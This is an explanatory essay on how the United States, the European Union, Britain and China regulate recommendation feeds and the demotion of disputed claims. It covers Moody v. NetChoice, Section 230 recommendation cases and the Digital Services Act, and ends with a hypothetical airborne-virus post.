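In 2018, the researcher Renée DiResta published the essay *Free Speech Is Not the Same As Free Reach*, and its title became a slogan. The idea is that a person's right to post does not oblige anyone to recommend the post to strangers, so a service can leave a doubtful claim online without recommending it. In *Debating social media content moderation*, a podcast transcript from the American free speech group FIRE, DiResta says that removing posts creates "forbidden knowledge" and usually backfires. She prefers limiting reach and adding context. She thinks blocking the lab-leak hypothesis was "a very bad call"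 because nobody had shown that the claim did harm.

Daphne Keller, a former Google lawyer at Stanford, accepts the slogan as a description of what companies may do, since they have no duty to host or promote users' speech. But in *Amplification and Its Discontents* (2021), she points out that governments have no such freedom, and that a law limiting a post's reach restricts the speaker much as a ban does.

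Keller relies on two lines of American cases. In *United States v. Playboy* (2000), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made cable operators limit access to pornographic channels, and wrote that the difference between "laws burdening and laws banning speech is but a matter of degree". The Court reasoned similarly in *Packingham*, where it did not excuse North Carolina's law on the ground that offenders could still speak on other websites. A law ordering X to demote a particular claim would therefore face the same strict test as a law ordering X to delete it. The government would have to show a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it.

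The second line begins with *Smith v. California* (1959), in which a bookseller had been convicted for stocking an obscene book. The Court held that a state could not punish booksellers who did not know what their books contained, because booksellers would then sell only books they had inspected. A service facing penalties for its recommendations has a similar reason to be overcautious. Suppose recommending a post would bring in $500 of advertising. If the post's claim is false, there is a 1% chance that a court will order the service to pay $1 million, an expected cost of $10,000. The service saves money by demoting any post with more than a 5% chance of being false (500 ÷ 10,000). If the harm from a false claim equals the value of a true one, a 50% threshold would be best for the public. The service sets it far lower because it pays for the harm from false claims but loses only $500 of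 advertising when it demotes a true one.

Keller also questions why a law would only require services to demote illegal posts. If software could identify those posts reliably, the law should require services to delete them. If it can't, services ordered to demote illegal posts will also demote lawful ones.

The law review article *Amplified Speech* argues for regulating reach. Speaking to others helps people form their beliefs and take part in politics, but the article claims that an audience of millions adds little to either. On its account, the main justification for a right to such an audience is the value to listeners, who need to hear a wide range of views and the replies to them. The law could then limit mass reach where it keeps them from doing so. But the article proposes a change in American constitutional law, while Keller describes the law as courts have applied it.

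Keller is more hopeful about rules that don't depend on a post's content. One such rule, a "circuit breaker", would slow any post that spreads too fast, without anyone having to decide whether a new virus is airborne. But it would slow accurate breaking news along with rumours, and it would favour people who already have an audience. In Keller's example, no account may add more than 10% to its followers in a day. An aerosol scientist with 300 followers would need two months to reach 100,000, while an account with a million could gain that many in a day. Keller thinks privacy and competition laws that give users more control over ranking have the best prospects.

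### Ranking as editorial judgement

In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered state attempts to give some posts more reach. Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 to stop large services from disfavouring users' views. The Texas law barred services from removing or "de-boosting" posts because of their viewpoint. Justice Elena Kagan compared a feed to a newspaper's opinion page, where other people write the contributions but the editor chooses and arranges them. The First Amendment protects those choices, and a state may not override them to produce a mix of views it considers fairer.

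The Court's examples of posts that services may disfavour include those that "discourage the use of vaccines" or "advise phony treatments for diseases". A service therefore exercises a constitutional right when it demotes a health claim, even if the claim later proves correct. The same reasoning is a serious obstacle to *Amplified Speech*, because the Court refused to let government improve the marketplace of ideas by changing what private editors present.

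*Moody* is less conclusive than it sounds. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered, and only five of the nine justices joined the passages on feeds, which Justice Alito called non-binding. The Court also did not rule on feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without any content standards of the company's own. *In NetChoice Cases, Supreme Court Labels a Surprisingly Narrow Class*, by the American privacy group EPIC, stresses that the government can still regulate even the protected kind of curation if it has a valid reason.

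In a concurrence quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Four Justices in Netchoice Flag Question Whether First Amendment Protects AI-Curated Materials*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote that if people at a company decide to remove posts taking some position on a public-health issue, and build an algorithm to find them, the First Amendment protects that decision. She was less sure about an algorithm that simply shows people whatever it predicts they will like.

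In August 2026, a federal judge in California ruled on a challenge by Meta, Google and TikTok to a state law that restricts addictive feeds for minors unless a parent consents. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026), a law firm's analysis, reports that Judge Edward Davila compared such a feed to a mirror of the user's own interests and held that it was not the companies' speech. The case is on appeal, but the judge declined to suspend enforcement in the meantime. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) objects that the ruling protects a company's choice to block a post but not its choice to recommend one. In April, New York appeals judges hearing the state's suit against TikTok had also expressed doubt that its algorithm is protected speech. One asked whether the First Amendment protects "human beings or artificial intelligence",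 according to Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Doubt ‘Faceless’ TikTok Algorithm Is Protected Speech* (2026).

If Davila's reading survives, American law will protect demoting disputed claims more strongly than ranking by engagement. X's feed does both, since its labels apply the company's judgement of content and its score adds up predicted reactions. X could argue that the weights in that score are judgements too, because somebody at the company chose them.

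### Liability for recommendations

Section 230, a federal law from 1996, bars anyone from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a defamatory claim, the victim can sue the user but generally not the service. Courts now disagree about whether this protection applies when the service recommends the post.

In *Tawainna Anderson v. TikTok Inc* (August 2024), the Third Circuit considered the case of a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to her. The court reasoned that *Moody* treats a curated feed as the service's own expression, while Section 230 covers only other people's expression. TikTok therefore had no immunity for its recommendations, and the girl's mother could continue her lawsuit.

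The law professor Eric Goldman objected that this leaves Section 230 with no effect, since every service has to select and arrange what it shows. MediaPost's *Court Narrows Section 230, Revives Suit Against TikTok Over Algorithms* quotes Goldman and Keller, who made a similar point. Truth on the Market's *Between a TikTok and a Hard Place* (2024) adds that *Moody* never calls a feed "first-party speech". An anthology can be its editor's work for some purposes while its poems remain the poets'. McBrien's *In Anderson v. TikTok, the Third Circuit Applies Questionable First Amendment Reasoning* (2024) agrees with the outcome, but on the ground that the claim concerned TikTok's own design.

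| Decision | Is the ranking the service's own speech? | Does Section 230 cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| *Moody*, U.S. Supreme Court, 2024 | Yes, when it applies the company's content rules | Not decided |
| *Anderson*, Third Circuit, 2024 | Yes | No |
| *M.P. v. Meta*, Fourth Circuit, 2025 | Not decided | Yes |
| *Patterson*, New York Appellate Division, 2025 | Yes, as a second ground | Yes |
| *Meta v. Bonta*, federal court in California, 2026 | No, if it only follows users' behaviour | Not decided |

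In the Fourth Circuit case, the daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's algorithm had radicalised the killer. The New York Appellate Division's *Patterson v Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) arose from a similar claim about the gunman who killed ten Black people at a Buffalo supermarket in 2022 after absorbing racist conspiracy theories online.

On 23 November 2026, New York's highest court voted 4–3 to uphold the dismissals of the Buffalo cases (Peltz, 2026, *Social media firms not liable for the 2022 Buffalo mass shooting*), but it did not settle the main question. For Meta, Google and Reddit, the majority relied on causation instead of Section 230, finding the gunman's acts too extraordinary to be a foreseeable result of how the companies had designed their services. Goldman (2026, *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable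 for Buffalo Shooting*) points to a footnote that limits the ruling to cases where the design harmed someone other than the people suing. A person who followed recommended advice to drink methanol would have been harmed directly, so that case would look more like *Anderson* than Buffalo.

Even with a weaker Section 230, few disputes over health claims would reach a jury. A plaintiff would still have to show that the service broke a legal duty and caused an injury, and a false statement about a virus is usually lawful. But the cost of defending a lawsuit can change a company's behaviour even if the company wins. *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit let 2,400 lawsuits over addictive design proceed in August 2026. The court treated Section 230 as a defence against liability, not a protection against being sued. Techdirt calls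 the ruling a huge loss because the law's main benefit was to end weak cases early.

The Algorithm Accountability Act, which Senators John Curtis and Mark Kelly introduced in November 2025, would go further by requiring large services to take reasonable care that their recommendations do not cause foreseeable injury or death. R Street Institute's *Regulating Algorithmic Content Distribution and Moderation by Online Platforms* warns that too much regulation of this kind invites government control over the flow of information. Because the bill covers only physical injury, it would not affect most arguments about politics and science, but a company's lawyers might still see a possible injury in almost any medical claim.

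### When officials press a company

Officials can also influence a feed without a new law, by contacting the company that runs it. In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users sued federal officials who had urged companies to act against posts about COVID-19 and elections. In June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring the case. Justice Barrett wrote that they had not linked particular restrictions to particular officials. The companies had their own reasons to restrict such posts and had begun doing so before some of the contacts.

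The Court therefore never decided whether the officials had violated the First Amendment. A month earlier, in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, it had unanimously repeated the rule that officials may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it into suppressing speech. *Murthy* left open whether urgent, repeated requests from a government that also regulates the company count as persuasion or coercion. Alito, writing for the three dissenters, thought the White House had probably coerced Facebook.

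It also left anyone who sues with a difficult task. Suppose a service demotes a doctor's post after a call from a health official. The doctor must discover the demotion and show that the call caused it. To stop future interference, the doctor must also show that it is likely to happen again. Tools such as X's Under the Hood can help reveal a demotion. As for proving the cause, Jonathan Rauch, who took part in the podcast with DiResta, asked whether outside groups should put every request to a platform on a public register. His question was about outside groups, but a register that also covered government officials would supply the evidence the plaintiffs in *Murthy* lacked.

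Sometimes officials supply that evidence themselves. In October 2025, Attorney General Pam Bondi announced that Facebook had removed a group sharing sightings of immigration agents in Chicago after the Justice Department contacted the company. FIRE sued in February 2026.

Speakers have little recourse against the companies, because the First Amendment binds only government. But Donald Trump received settlements in 2025 over accounts suspended in 2021, including $25 million from Meta and $24.5 million from YouTube. He was president by then, and few other suspended users can expect a similar result.

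### The European Union's duties

Since August 2023, the European Union's Digital Services Act has applied to the largest services, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It regulates how a service runs its feed, but it does not make false claims illegal or appoint any official to rule on them.

- **Article 27** requires a service to explain in plain language the main criteria its ranking uses, why some count for more than others, and how users can change them.
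- **Article 34** requires the largest services to assess "systemic risks" at least once a year. These include harm to public health, to elections and civic debate, and to freedom of expression.
- **Article 35** requires them to reduce those risks by reasonable and proportionate means, such as changing their ranking algorithms.
- **Article 38** requires them to offer at least one version of each feed that does not rely on profiling, the automated use of personal data to judge someone's interests or behaviour.

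The duties in Articles 34 and 35 of the EU's Digital Services Act can conflict. A service that demotes the claim that a new virus is airborne may reduce one risk to public health but create another, and it also limits debate. The law requires the service to weigh these risks but does not specify how much weight each should get. In a serious public health crisis, Article 36 lets the European Commission require a service to act for up to three months, although the company still chooses the measures.

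Article 38 is more precise, but it does not require a chronological feed. A service can comply by offering a feed that shows everybody the same popular videos, as TikTok does, and those may include a startling rumour. The duty to offer a feed without profiling also achieves little if users cannot easily keep that feed on. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ordered Meta to stop returning Dutch users to the profiled feed after they had chosen another.

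The Commission can fine a service up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for misleading blue checkmarks, an inadequate advertising archive and barriers to researchers. The Commission did not rule on any disputed claim in that case, but other investigations are more closely related to public debate. In April 2024, it began examining Meta's demotion of political content on Facebook and Instagram. In December 2024, it opened a case on TikTok's recommendations after Romania annulled the first round of its presidential election amid suspicions of foreign interference. In January 2026, it extended its investigation of X to cover the risks of the platform's ranking systems, including the switch to one based on Grok.

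### Britain's proposal and China's rules

In July 2025, after the 2024 riots, Britain's House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee proposed a more direct rule. It said the government should compel services to find and deprioritise content that fact-checkers have rated misleading, or that cites unreliable sources, where it could cause significant harm. The committee wanted proportionate limits on reach that would not censor lawful expression.

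This would put into law much of what Facebook used to do voluntarily, with the same weaknesses, since fact-checkers often disagree and their checks often arrive late. The significant harm condition would exclude many trivial posts but include most unsettled medical claims.

The government's response in October 2025 agreed with many of the committee's conclusions but did not adopt the proposal. It relied mainly on the Online Safety Act 2023, which focuses on illegal content and protecting children. Parliament had dropped a plan to regulate "legal but harmful" content for adults while the Act was still a bill. The Act did make it an offence for someone to send a message they know to be false, intending to cause non-trivial harm, but a person who sincerely advances an unsettled claim does not commit that offence.

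Some of China's rules for recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, resemble Europe's. Services must explain the basic principles of their algorithms, let users turn off personalised recommendations and provide a way to complain. But services must also promote "mainstream values" and fill prominent places, such as home pages and lists of trending searches, with content that reflects them. Services able to influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the state. Only organisations with official permission may supply news.

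The Chinese rules therefore use the state's own position to decide which claims deserve reach. The danger of this for unsettled health claims was clear before the rules existed. On 30 December 2019, the Wuhan doctor Li Wenliang warned colleagues in a private chat group about patients with what looked like SARS. Police reprimanded him for making false statements. The disease was COVID-19, a close relative of SARS. In January 2020, China's Supreme People's Court published a commentary suggesting that the public might have been better off believing the "rumour". The authorities withdrew the reprimand in March, after Li had died of the disease.

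### One claim under each regime

Suppose a new respiratory virus appears in 2027, and health agencies say it spreads mainly through droplets. An engineer posts that the virus hangs in the air and that people should open their windows. A million people see the post within a day. The service then demotes the post for contradicting official advice, and six months later the agencies change their advice.

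| Regime | Who decides the claim's status? | Could the state require the demotion? | What can the engineer do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The service | Almost certainly not | Use any appeal the service offers; sue officials if they coerced it |
| European Union | The service, under its own terms | Not by ruling on the claim, but it can require action on health risks | Demand reasons, appeal, use an outside dispute body or go to court |
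| United Kingdom, current law | The service | Not for a sincere, lawful claim | Complain to the service |
| United Kingdom, committee's proposal | Fact-checkers | Yes, through a general duty | Depends on the appeal rights Parliament adds |
| China | The state | Yes | Complain to the service or the authorities |

American law gives the engineer the strongest protection against the government but very little against the company. A state could not order the service to restore the post's reach, because *Moody* protects the decision to demote it. The Supreme Court left open whether a state can even make the service explain that decision. The Florida and Texas laws required services to give reasons for removing or altering posts, and the two appeals courts disagreed about that requirement. One thought that explaining millions of decisions a day was too heavy a burden, while the other thought that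 companies could expand their existing complaint systems.

European law requires such explanations. Under Article 17, a service that demotes a post as illegal or contrary to its terms must tell the author and give reasons. Under Article 20, the author can appeal, and the service may not leave the decision to software alone. Under Article 21, the author can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, which normally has 90 days to decide, though its decision does not bind the service. But Article 17 does not apply if the engineer's post falls in the ranking only because the service changed its weights, since the service has not judged the post.

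The appeal may also come too late. After 90 days, X's feed would long since have dropped the engineer's post, so winning would bring it few new readers. The Digital Services Act requires a service to reverse a decision it finds was wrong, but not to make up for the lost audience. A service could do so by recommending the post again with a note that the advice had changed, but none of these regimes requires that.
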